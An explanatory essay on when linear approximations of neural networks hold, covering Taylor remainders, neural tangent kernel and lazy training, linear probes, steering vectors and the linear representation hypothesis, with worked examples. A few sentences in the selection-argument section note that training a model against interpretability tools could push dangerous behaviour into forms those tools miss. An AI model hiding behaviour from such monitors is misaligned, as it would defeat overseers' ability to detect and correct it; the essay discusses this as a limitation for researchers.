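# When Linear Approximations Mislead About Neural Networks and Learned Agents

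## What it means to linearize a learned system

Linearizing a complicated function means replacing it, near a chosen point, with the straight line or flat plane tangent to it there. Engineers linearize the equations of robots, and physicists those of pendulums, because they can solve linear equations exactly. Researchers linearize neural networks for the same reason, since they can solve almost nothing about a modern network exactly. Their results are strictly true only of the linear approximation, and how much carries over to the network depends on how closely the two agree.

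### Networks and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes a vector of numbers, which may encode an image or a piece of text, and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. A layer's outputs for a given input are its activations, and researchers treat them as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

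Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the model θ·x, weights times input, is ordinary linear regression and fails on any interesting nonlinear problem. Stacking more of these layers without a nonlinear step between them does not help, because the product of two matrices is another matrix.

Training sets a network's weights by reducing the loss, a single number that measures the network's errors on a set of examples. At each step, gradient descent calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore makes a new local linear approximation at every step, whereas theorists who linearize a network usually make one approximation and use it for the entire training run.

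### The Taylor expansion and its remainder

Take a function f, a chosen point w₀ and a displacement Δ away from it. The first-order Taylor expansion is

f(w₀ + Δ) = f(w₀) + J·Δ + R(Δ)

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of first derivatives at w₀. The linearization keeps the first two terms on the right. R is the remainder, everything the linearization leaves out.

For a smooth function, the remainder grows with the square of the displacement. J gives the slope at w₀, but the slope changes away from w₀. If the second derivative is about M, the slope at distance t is off by about M·t. Adding up these slope errors from w₀ out to distance δ gives a remainder of about ½·M·δ². Doubling the displacement therefore quadruples the error but only doubles the predicted change J·Δ, so the error as a share of the predicted change is proportional to the distance.

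It follows that a linearization has no single accuracy. It is good to a given tolerance within a given radius, and the radius depends on the curvature. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, writes the requirement for a network as ΔᵀHΔ ≪ Δᵀ∇f, where ∇f is the vector of first derivatives and H the matrix of second derivatives: over the distance that training moves the weights, the curvature term must be far smaller than the slope term. (ReLU has a corner at zero, where the square rule fails. A linearization of ReLU itself is exact up to the corner, and beyond it the error grows in proportion to the distance.)

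### Four meanings of "linear"

Millidge argued in an April 2023 blog post, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, that networks are close to linear inside. One reader asked what was supposed to be linear in what, such as activations, weights, or the change in weights since the start of training. Another proposed testing the claim directly by scaling and adding inputs to an image classifier and checking whether the outputs scaled and added as well. Millidge replied that the map from input to output is clearly nonlinear and that the claim concerned the features inside, having already noted in a footnote to the post that a fully linear network would be a glorified linear regression. Nobody in this field defends linearity of the whole input-output map, so evidence against it doesn't refute the claims people do make, which concern four other objects.

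One is the output as a function of the weights, with the input held fixed. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the linearized network as

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the weights at the start of training. This is a straight-line function of the weights θ. In the input x it remains highly nonlinear, because the derivative ∇f depends on x in a complicated way. The theory of the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output on another, uses this approximation.

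Simon and colleagues compare models that are linear in their weights with deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers with the nonlinear functions removed. A deep linear network's output is linear in its input but nonlinear in its weights, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) showed that these networks learn with long plateaus followed by sudden drops in error, much as ordinary nonlinear networks do. Karkada calls models "linearized" if they are linear in their weights and "linear" if they are linear in their inputs.

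A separate literature studies the activations of trained networks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the sentiment of a sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a network represents a feature linearly if the feature's presence corresponds to a fixed direction φ in activation space, so that the projection φᵀh(x) detects it, where h(x) is the vector of activations. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks do store features this way. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "linear" in this claim. The weaker meaning requires only that a feature have its own one-dimensional direction. The stronger also requires representations to add and scale, so that two features together give the sum of their vectors and twice as much of a feature gives twice the vector. Neither meaning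 involves a derivative or a chosen point, so there is no Taylor remainder to bound, and the argument about squared displacement doesn't help predict where the claim will fail.

A linear probe is linear in yet another sense, because the researcher builds it that way. It is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Its success shows that a flat boundary separates the labels on the data at hand, but the activations may still be arranged along a curve. Suppose a network placed the seven days of the week in order around a circle. A straight line would separate Saturday and Sunday from the other five days, so a probe for "weekend" would score perfectly, even though no single direction orders the days.

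Control engineers, finally, linearize the dynamics of a system that they want to steer. Here x stands for the state of the system (the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, say) and u for the action. Tedrake (2009), in *The Acrobot and Cart-Pole*, expands the equations of motion of a two-link robot around its upright balance point x*, u* and obtains

rate of change of x ≈ A(x − x*) + B(u − u*)

with constant matrices A and B. This is a Taylor expansion again, taken in states and actions where the theory of training takes it in weights. It supplies the model for the linear quadratic regulator, a controller whose action is a fixed matrix times the state. In a guide to balancing a double pendulum this way, DFKI's *Linear Quadratic Regulator (LQR)*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, adds the notion of a region of attraction: the set of starting states from which the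 system returns to the balance point. Outside that region the linear controller fails to bring the pendulum back, even though nothing in its own equations marks the border.

Linearity in one of these objects does not imply linearity in another. If a network's weights change so much during training that its linearization at initialization is useless, the trained network may still represent features as directions in its activations. A feature may also correspond to a direction at one layer even though later layers respond very nonlinearly to changes along that direction.

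### A network with two weights

The smallest deep linear network has two weights and computes f(x) = a·b·x. Suppose both weights start at 1, so the slope a·b is 1, and training raises the slope to a target T.

The derivative of a·b is b with respect to a, and a with respect to b. Both equal 1 at the starting point, so the linearized slope is 1 + (a − 1) + (b − 1). If both weights change by d, the linearized slope becomes 1 + 2d, which reaches the target T when d = (T − 1)/2. The same step gives the real network a slope of (1 + d)² = 1 + 2d + d². The remainder is d², which is d/2 as a fraction of the intended change 2d.

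| Target slope | Step d from the linear model | Real slope after that step | Error as a share of the intended change | Step that gradient descent takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 1.1025 | 2.5% | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 25% | 0.414 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6.25 | 75% | 1 |

Equal steps are the right ones to compare because Saxe and colleagues proved that gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant in this system, so weights that start equal stay equal. Training on the real network ends at a = b = √T, which gives the last column. Training does not overshoot because it recomputes the slope as it goes, whereas a single linearization used over the whole distance fails for a target of 4.

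The linear model also gets the speed wrong. In the equation that Saxe and colleagues derive, the slope u changes at the rate 2u(T − u), in suitable units of time. In the linearized network, the rate is 2(T − u). The two rates agree at the start, where u = 1. With a target of T = 4, the real network learns about four times as fast when u is close to the target. It covers 90% of the distance to the target in 0.45 units of time, compared with 1.15 for the linear model.

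A calculation at the starting point can warn of this trouble. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) observe in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that a model and its linearization always follow nearly the same path early in training. They reserve the term "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the two stay close until the end. Their criterion for squared error is that the distance to the target times the size of the second derivative, divided by the squared size of the first derivative, should be far below 1. In the two-weight network, the distance is T − 1, the second derivative has size 1 and the squared first derivative is 1² + 1² = 2. The result is (T − 1)/2, which equals d and is 0.05, 0.5 and 1.5 for the three targets. A small value guarantees lazy training, but the condition is not necessary, so a large value is only a warning.

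The linear model's accuracy also depends on the starting weights, even when the output has to change by the same amount. If the same network starts at a = b = 10, its slope is 100. Raising the slope to 103 is an increase of 3, the same as going from 1 to 4, but each weight now needs a step of only 0.15 because a given step changes the slope more when the weights are larger. The error falls from 75% of the intended change to 0.75%. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) makes the general point that the linear regime is a by-product of specific choices in how one parametrizes a network. Adding depth increases the error. With three weights all starting at 1, the linear model gives a step of 1 per weight to reach a slope of 4, but the actual slope is 2³ = 8.

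*Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) reports a similar experiment on a real recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself over time. The researchers solved the linearized problem for a task of producing a sine wave, then inserted the resulting weight change into the full network. Its output fit the training points better as the network grew, but they still concluded that the linear approximation was not valid. They attributed this to the recurrence, which makes the network's trajectory a more nonlinear function of the weights the longer it runs. However, they judged that the linearized system gave good insight into the solution that gradient descent found.

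### Ranking, magnitude and intervention

That last verdict makes sense given what the linear model is for. Suppose someone trains many copies of the two-weight network from a = b = 1, each to a different target above 1. An observer who can see only a wants to know about the slope. Training keeps the weights equal, so the slope is a². The observer uses the tangent line at a = 1, which is 1 + 2(a − 1).

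The line ranks the networks correctly from shallow to steep, since it rises whenever a² does. A common score for ranking is the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so even a perfect AUC gives no information about their magnitudes. The line is less accurate on magnitudes. For a network with a = 2, it gives a slope of 3, but the real slope is 4.

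If the observer now takes the original network and sets a to 2 by hand, leaving b at 1, the slope becomes 2. The line predicted 3, and the exact curve a² would do worse, predicting 4. Both predictions assume that a equals b, which is no longer true after the intervention. Training had made the two equal in every network the observer had seen, so more data of the same kind would not have helped.

Testing interventions one at a time can also mislead. The full linearization, 1 + (a − 1) + (b − 1), is exact at any distance if only a or only b moves. Someone who checked each weight separately would find no error and would miss the 75% error that appears when both move by 1.5.

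Different uses of a linear approximation require different kinds of accuracy. A company that sends the most suspicious one percent of a model's outputs to human reviewers needs little more than a correct ranking. Someone estimating how much a training run will change a model's behaviour needs correct magnitudes. Anyone who edits activations to remove a behaviour needs to know what the edit will do, including to activations unlike those the network produces by itself. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the activations, can modify it. Earlier theoretical work unified the two under a suitable choice of inner product, but Lee and colleagues point out that the result covers only a network's last layer.

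## Three views of how far linear analyses can be trusted

Few researchers deny that networks represent some features as directions, but they disagree about how much of a network's behavior its linear part explains. Some think the linear part is nearly sufficient for understanding and controlling a network. Others think the important computation is nonlinear and that linear tools are bad at detecting it. A more cautious group doubts that the question has a general answer, and makes linear claims only about a particular model, over a particular range and for a particular purpose.

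### Close enough to linear where it matters

*Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* makes the optimistic case. Millidge called the idea "pretty speculative" but found the amount of circumstantial evidence for it surprising.

Much of that evidence concerns activations. In image generators that encode a face as a short vector, moving along one direction adds sunglasses and moving along another lengthens the hair. Linear probes recover a fair amount of information, and one method finds a direction for truth without using statements labelled true or false. Deleting a few directions often removes a concept from a model. Other evidence concerns weights. Averaging the weights of models fine-tuned from the same starting point gives a working model, and averaging the checkpoints of a single training run gives a better model than any one checkpoint. Users of the image generator Stable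 Diffusion merge whole models by weighted sum. They also add and mix LoRAs, small sets of weight changes that adapt a model to a style or task, and get roughly the results they would expect.

No item on the list proves much alone. Successful weight averaging, for example, does not show that any concept has a direction in activation space. The argument is that plain addition worked in many loosely related settings, though nothing guaranteed it would. One reader dismissed the whole list as "a big non sequitur".

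Millidge also gave reasons to expect linear structure. Gradient descent favours simple solutions, and linear ones are simple. Representations that combine by addition compress and generalize well, which matters more when the data are too varied to memorize. Designers have settled on nearly linear functions such as ReLU because gradient descent struggles with strongly nonlinear ones. The weights of larger networks also change less during training, so a Taylor expansion should fit them better. Millidge also proposed that most abstractions are naturally linear, but added only "(why?)". In reply, a reader suggested that if distant parts of a system are nearly independent, their probabilities multiply, so their log-probabilities add, and a good summary of the whole is a sum over the parts. The reader called the approximation very loose.

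In the replies, Millidge made the claim more precise by describing a nonlinear encoder that turns the input into a vector z and a nonlinear decoder that turns z into the output. Adding two such vectors should give an output that combines their features, and stretching one along a direction should make the corresponding feature stronger in the output. Millidge guessed that networks are about 90% linear in this sense and called the number completely uncalibrated.

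Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a more mechanical reason in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The vast majority of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so directions are the natural format for whatever one layer passes to the next. If two features have strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂, the layer holds x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out either feature with a weighted sum. The step from features to activations is linear, although the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input.

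### The interference argument

Another reader of Millidge's post argued that having to represent so many concepts forces networks towards linear codes. A language model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. But high-dimensional spaces have room for an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles. Many concepts are active at once, and each slightly distorts the readings of the others.

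Suppose that the directions for features A and B have unit length and a dot product of 0.1, and that B is active with strength 1. A linear reading of A returns A's strength plus 0.1, so the error is 0.1 however strong A is. If the network instead responded to the square of the reading, later layers that read A would receive an error that depends on A's strength. It would be 0.01 with A absent, 0.21 with A at strength 1 and 1.01 with A at strength 5.

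The reader suspected that someone could prove linear codes the most robust, but had no proof. In the example, however, squaring cuts the false signal from 0.1 to 0.01 when A is absent, so a nonlinear readout can suppress interference. Elhage and colleagues found that crowding depends on this suppression. They trained small models to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. A purely linear model kept only as many features as it had dimensions. After they added a ReLU to the output, which can discard small false signals, the model stored extra features along overlapping directions, provided that most features were zero most of the time.

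Storing features linearly does not mean that later layers read them linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features that fit in a layer depends on whether they must be stored linearly or read linearly, although researchers have often treated the two requirements as equivalent.

Millidge answered the reader by linking interference to generalization. A network that memorizes its training examples can use a nonlinear code that bends around each one, and the bends may even help keep the examples apart. Handling new inputs requires a smoother code, which causes some interference.

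If the optimists are right, researchers could strengthen, remove or blend features at will, and they might build a lie detector by measuring the right direction while a model runs. Crowding would remain the main obstacle to a full account of the mechanism, but Millidge thought it would not hinder methods in which an optimizer searches for a direction that works. He complained that alignment research usually treats the network as an opponent to constrain instead of exploiting its convenient properties.

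### The nonlinear part does the work

A reader of the post objected to the appeal to large networks whose weights barely move. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at those inputs. In a linearized network, these gradients keep their initial values, so the kernel doesn't change during training. The reader argued that such a model leaves out feature learning and transfer, or using what a network learned on one task for another.

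In the standard theory of wide networks, the output is a weighted sum over N hidden neurons, divided by √N. If every neuron's activation shifts by about 1/√N in the direction that moves the output toward its target, the output shifts by about N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. The output can therefore reach its target even though each neuron's change shrinks toward zero as N grows. Training doesn't turn any neuron into a detector of wheels or cats, so any such detector would have to exist already in the random starting weights.

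Transfer fails for a related reason. Training a linearized network to convergence on a new task gives

f_new(x) = f_old(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f_old)

where K holds the kernel values between the new training inputs, k(x) those between x and the training inputs, and y the new labels. The last f_old is the list of old outputs on the training inputs. Earlier training enters only through f_old. Suppose the old task was to output +1 for pictures with eyes and −1 for the rest, and the new task reverses the signs. A network with an eye detector needs only to flip the weights on its output. The linearized network starts out wrong on every picture, and with few new examples it may do worse than if it had never seen the old task.

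This argument is conclusive against an exactly linearized network, and Millidge conceded that the tangent-kernel explanation is bad in its details, though useful at a coarse level. How far real networks depart from the linearized model is an empirical question. The argument also does not refute the claim about concepts.

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) criticized the ambitious form of that claim. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepted the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions. Smith objected to the strong form, that they represent all features this way, combined with the assumption that each direction has one meaning a person can understand. If both were true, a long enough list of directions would describe the whole model, and one could check the list for anything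 dangerous. Smith doubted that many people would defend this view outright but thought that research plans relied on it.

Researchers usually make such lists with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Anthropic had built one with 34 million directions and speculated that orders of magnitude more were left to find. Smith objected that a longer list can mean less understanding. A model that combines three colours with three shapes needs six directions, but an oversized dictionary may instead list all nine coloured shapes. At the extreme, it could have one entry per data point. Some directions might also mean nothing on their own, like a loop counter in a computer program.

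The deeper argument, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know things without representing them explicitly. A chess player may have an inner picture of the board, but choosing a move on that board is the same problem as choosing one on the real board, so at some point the player must act without consulting a further picture. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a network with a search through future moves. If it prefers one move because of a search 200 moves deep, it may have no component that represents the reason. Animals likewise behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that goal. Researchers could therefore fail to find a "goal" direction in a system that reliably pursues the goal.

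These arguments establish only a possibility. Smith would have been surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. Smith still thought directions were useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour, but objected to treating a list of them as a guarantee. In a later review of the essay, Smith wished the title had said "is wrong", because the regress of inner pictures had probably always refuted the versions of the view in which every feature has a readable meaning. Smith thought it more defensible, though still doubtful, that directions are a network's main internal format, whether or not people can interpret them.

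### The selection argument

Millidge raised the most awkward objection to the optimistic case, which is that people may perceive only linear features and miss the rest. Millidge listed this as another possible explanation of the evidence and called it the failure case. Another reader blamed habit, saying that machine-learning researchers try linear algebra first because they know it better than any other mathematics. Developers could make the problem worse by training a model against their own interpretability tools, since dangerous behaviour might then shift into nonlinear forms that the tools do not detect.

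*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small network to report two properties of its input, one linear and one highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly. Yet in the layer just before the output, the linear property explained over half of the variance in the activations, and the nonlinear one about 5%. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, showed clear clusters for the linear property and almost no trace of the nonlinear one. Part of the cause was that networks learn easy properties, such as the linear one, first. Networks can also encode a nonlinear property in several incompatible ways, which spreads the signal over more dimensions.

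That network's final step classified both properties linearly, so a probe trained with the right labels should find the hard one too. The experiment is much stronger evidence against methods that look for whatever varies most than against probes for a property the researcher has already chosen.

Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as a case in which probes would also fail. It allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so every intermediate result is present but not linearly readable. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and they take this as a hint that efficiency pushes learning systems towards simpler formats.

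Editing activations and watching the behaviour change does not remove the bias either. Researchers usually choose what to edit with the same tools, and a strong edit to one mechanism can hide the contributions of others. We would therefore expect a long record of linear successes whether linear structure is nearly everything or only the easiest part to find. To find out which is true, researchers have to start from the behaviour and measure how much of it the linear account leaves unexplained.

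### Good for a stated model, region and question

Engineers who linearize a machine ask how far they can go before the error matters. If the curvature is at most M, the error at distance δ is at most ½Mδ², so a tolerance of ε allows a distance of up to √(2ε/M). In the two-weight network described earlier, M is 1, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows a distance of about 0.14, which is a step of 0.1 in each weight. After that step, the real slope is 1.21 and the linear prediction is 1.20.

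A guarantee of this kind needs a bound on M, which is hard to get for a large network. No such bound exists for features and directions, so researchers have to find the limits by testing. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. They cite a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones scored 62–75%, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The dataset can matter as much as the definition of the feature. Adding and subtracting one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one.

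How far a linear analysis can be trusted also depends on the question being asked. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, compared networks with their linearizations on families of tasks of increasing difficulty. The same tasks were harder for both, but their accuracy often differed widely. The linearized models did better on one family and the real networks on another, so one could not tell from the linear model alone which would be more accurate. With small training sets, the weights moved less and the gap shrank.

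Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives a statistical reason to use a linear method even where the true relationship is nonlinear. A steering method must learn from limited examples how to change activations with over a thousand dimensions, and many flexible rules would fit those examples but fail elsewhere. A single fixed vector is less prone to this, but its error is larger wherever the behaviour does not correspond to a direction. Braun also distinguishes three properties that people tend to assume occur together: whether a direction tracks a feature in all contexts or only some, whether moving along it steadily strengthens the feature, and whether doing so leaves other features undisturbed. Steering often works well enough when these properties hold only partially.

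*Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise treats the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings. This cautious view is reasonable, but Lee and colleagues point out that the weak hypothesis is difficult to refute, because a failure for one feature does not count against the others. A result for one model also may not hold for its successor, so anyone who takes this view has to test again with every new model and every new use.

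### Where the views part

The three positions lead to different expectations on five points. The table states each expectation so that evidence could count against it. Some entries, especially those on agents, extend arguments that proponents made about single networks.

| | Close enough to linear | The nonlinear part does the work | Good within stated limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | A large network ends up roughly where its linearization does. | The kernel changes to suit the task, and the linearization misses much of what the network learns. | The two agree while the weights move little. Rankings survive longer than magnitudes. |
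| Concepts | Nearly all features that matter have directions. | Some important features have curved representations or no explicit one. | Some features have directions, depending on the model, the layer and the definition. |
| Readouts | A good probe keeps working on new kinds of data. | A probe can score well and still miss what drives the behaviour. | The score holds for similar data, and a new use needs a new test. |
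| Interventions | Effects grow in proportion to the push, and separate pushes add up. | Pushes often fail or have side effects, even along directions that probes read well. | Effects are predictable up to some strength, which someone has to measure. |
| Agents in a loop | A linear model is good enough to predict and correct the agent. | The agent reaches situations where the linear model fails, or plans in ways it omits. | The model works inside a region, and the agent's own actions may carry it out. |

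A person can combine positions from different columns of the table without contradiction. Millidge gave up most of the first column's position on training but kept its position on concepts. For an optimist, readouts and interventions are closely linked, because if z really behaves like a linear space, the direction that detects a feature should also control it. The other two positions give no reason to expect this.

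Agents differ from the other four cases because errors can build up. Suppose a linear model mispredicts each step by the same small amount, and the loop multiplies the existing error by 0.9 per step. The total error settles at about ten times the one-step error. If the multiplier is 1.1 instead, the total after 50 steps is more than 1,100 times the one-step error. A test of single steps would give the same result in both cases.

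## Does a network trained from scratch stay close to its linear approximation?

Very wide networks stay close to their linear approximation if their designers scale the weights in a particular way, but most networks that perform well do not. The evidence concerns the neural tangent kernel, which must barely change during training for a linearization made at the start to stay accurate to the end.

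### From gradient descent to a kernel

Suppose a network has to fit m examples with inputs x₁ … xₘ and labels y₁ … yₘ, and the loss is ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². With very small steps, gradient descent moves the weights θ at the rate

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the output on xᵢ. By the chain rule, the output on any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

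df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

and Θ is the neural tangent kernel. If the output on xᵢ is too high, training lowers it, and it also lowers the output on x in proportion to Θ(x, xᵢ).

The equation assumes small steps but is otherwise exact for any smooth network, as long as one recomputes Θ as the weights change. The linearized network keeps Θ at its starting value.

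Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, and r the vector of errors on them. Then dr/dt = −Kr. If K stays fixed, the component of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks to e^(−λt) of its original size after time t. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, derived this solution and used it to argue for stopping training early, since the components with large eigenvalues converge first.

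If two similar training inputs each have kernel value 1 with themselves and 0.8 with each other, K has eigenvalue 1.8 for errors that the two inputs share and 0.2 for errors of opposite sign. If the outputs start at zero, the error falls by 90% in 1.3 units of time when both labels are +1, and in 11.5 units when one label is +1 and the other is −1. With a fixed kernel, we can therefore calculate before training which distinctions the network will learn quickly and which it will hardly learn at all.

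### Why great width freezes the kernel

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel of a fully connected network approaches a fixed limit as its hidden layers grow, and stays there during training. The limit depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the starting weights. Their proof required a smooth nonlinear function, which rules out ReLU, though they did not think the restriction was essential. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, added a rate. For layers of width n, the outputs of the network and of its linearization stay within a distance proportional to 1/√n throughout training, provided that the learning rate is below a threshold. (Larger steps raise a separate question about stability.)

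A wider version of the two-weight network shows the mechanism. It has n pairs of weights:

f(x) = (1/√n)(a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)x

Every b starts at 1. Half of the a's start at 1 and half at −1, so the output starts at zero. The kernel is xx′ times the average of aᵢ² + bᵢ² over the n pairs, so it starts at 2xx′. Gradient descent has an exact solution here. By the time the slope reaches a target T, the average has risen from 2 to 2√(1 + T²/n). For a target of 4, the kernel triples with two pairs, grows by 8% with 100 pairs and by less than 0.1% with 10,000.

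Each pair has to move only a little, like the neurons of a wide network. These small changes mostly cancel in the kernel, because aᵢ² + bᵢ² rises where aᵢ started at 1 and falls where it started at −1, leaving a change of order 1/n. Lee and colleagues also found that the kernels of ReLU networks with three hidden layers changed by an amount closer to 1/n than to the theoretical upper bound of order 1/√n.

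### Lazy training at any width

Chizat and colleagues argued that this behaviour comes from the scale of the model's output, and that width is only one way to produce it. Multiplying the output by a large number α reduces the weight change needed for a given output change by a factor of α. The weights then stay in a region where curvature hardly matters.

Suppose we train 100(ab − 1)x instead of the original network a·b·x, again starting from a = b = 1. Subtracting 1 makes the slope start at zero. The linear model predicts that the slope rises by 200d when both weights move by d, so a rise of 3, the same as from 1 to 4 in the unscaled network, needs d = 0.015. The actual rise is 100(1.015² − 1) = 3.0225. The error is 0.75% of the intended change, compared with 75% without the scaling.

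The subtraction is essential because without it, scaling up the output also scales up the distance to the target. The scaled network would start with a slope of 100 and have to come down to 4. In the linear model, changing each weight by −0.48 brings the slope to 4, but the real slope after that step is 27.

Chizat and colleagues proved that, over a fixed training time, the gap between a smooth model's outputs and those of its linearization shrinks in proportion to 1/α if the model's output starts at zero. This holds however narrow the model is. (They divide the loss by α² so that training runs at a comparable speed.) Raising α therefore gradually turns an ordinary network into its linearization. When they raised it from 1 to ten million on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell and then levelled off. In a second experiment with wider networks,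 the standard versions of two image classifiers, ResNet and VGG-11, scored 91.0% and 89.7% on new images. Their linearized versions scored 56.7% and 61.7%, below the 82% to 84% that others had reported for linear methods built on features chosen in advance.

Some of that gap comes from slow training. The linearized networks reached only 55% and 61% accuracy on the images they were trained on, because their kernels had some very small eigenvalues and the corresponding parts of the error barely shrank. In other work, a linearized network with an architecture designed to avoid this problem reached 77.4%, which is much better but still more than ten points below the ordinary networks.

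### Where the linearization predicted well

In early experiments, Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons to separate two classes in 256 CIFAR-10 images. The linearization closely matched the network's outputs, loss and even individual weights. Agreement was similar for a wide residual network, with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Kernels computed from the finite networks predicted training better than the infinite-width formula did.

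Lee and colleagues used small learning rates, and the gap between the network and its linear approximation grew with the size of the dataset, though widening the network could offset this. With the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use, the two models could drift far apart late in training, because some outputs keep growing instead of settling at a target. Lee and colleagues suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might be in the linear regime. Chizat and colleagues replied, in effect, that wide networks can be "lazy", meaning they stay close to their linear approximation, but that the ones that perform well are far from that limit. Both claims fit the data, because a close match between a network and its linear approximation doesn't show that either performs well.

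Linear approximations are more reliable early in training. In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that a two-layer network starts out learning like a linear model of its inputs, for a class of well-behaved input distributions. This model is much simpler than the linearization in the weights. The proof does not require extreme width, and the network can leave the linear regime later. How soon it leaves depends on the task. One image classifier trained on 64,000 examples performed similarly to its initial kernel for about 140 batches, or half a pass through the data.

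Small datasets are another favourable case, because the weights move less, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found.

### Ranking tasks by difficulty

The same researchers found a way to use the kernel even when the gaps in accuracy are large. They define the alignment of a task f, with labels +1 and −1, as the average of f(x)Θ(x, x′)f(x′) over pairs of inputs. Alignment is high if inputs that are similar under the kernel tend to share a label. In the two-input example above, it is 0.9 if the labels are equal and 0.1 if they are opposite.

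To vary the alignment systematically, they kept the CIFAR-10 images and replaced the labels. In each new task, an image's label was the sign of one eigenfunction of the network's own kernel, the equivalent of an eigenvector for a whole distribution of inputs. On tasks with smaller eigenvalues, both the networks and their linearizations were less accurate, and the networks needed more training steps and moved further from their starting weights. In a second family of tasks, the label was the side of a plane on which an input lay, and the plane's orientation varied between tasks. Alignment again predicted which tasks were harder for the networks.

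On the eigenfunction tasks, however, the linearized models were much more accurate than the networks. On the plane tasks the networks were well ahead.

This happens because the kernel rotates towards the labels during training. Its alignment with the training task rises far more than its alignment with other tasks, which helps the network fit the training data faster. To check the effect on new data, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a ResNet on the 400th eigenfunction, then trained a linear model with the ResNet's final kernel. This model fitted the training labels faster than one with the initial kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower, about the same as the ResNet's, because feature learning had overfitted.

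Labels built from a kernel's own eigenfunctions favour that kernel, so results on these tasks are weak evidence about ordinary images or text. They do show that feature learning doesn't always help.

### Networks gain more from extra data

Comparing two models' accuracies on one dataset can mislead, since their ranking may reverse as the dataset grows. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared rates of improvement instead. If the test error falls roughly as n^(−β) with n training examples, the exponent β measures how much a learner gains from more data. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in synthetic pictures, and fitted β for the network, its empirical kernel at the start of training, and the infinite-width kernel. The last column below follows from the exponents.

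| Learner | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empirical kernel at the start | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

The result held across widths and learning rates. Networks a quarter as wide and sixteen times as wide had exponents of about 0.28. Tripling the learning rate gave 0.333, and dividing it by ten gave 0.262. All three learners must agree at infinite width, because Vyas and colleagues chose a scaling for which the theorem holds. Widening the network should therefore make it worse at some point. With the training set fixed, test performance first improved with width and then, as expected, declined towards that of the infinite-width kernel. They point out that the theorem applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, while in practice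 nearly everyone trains on far more examples than the network's width.

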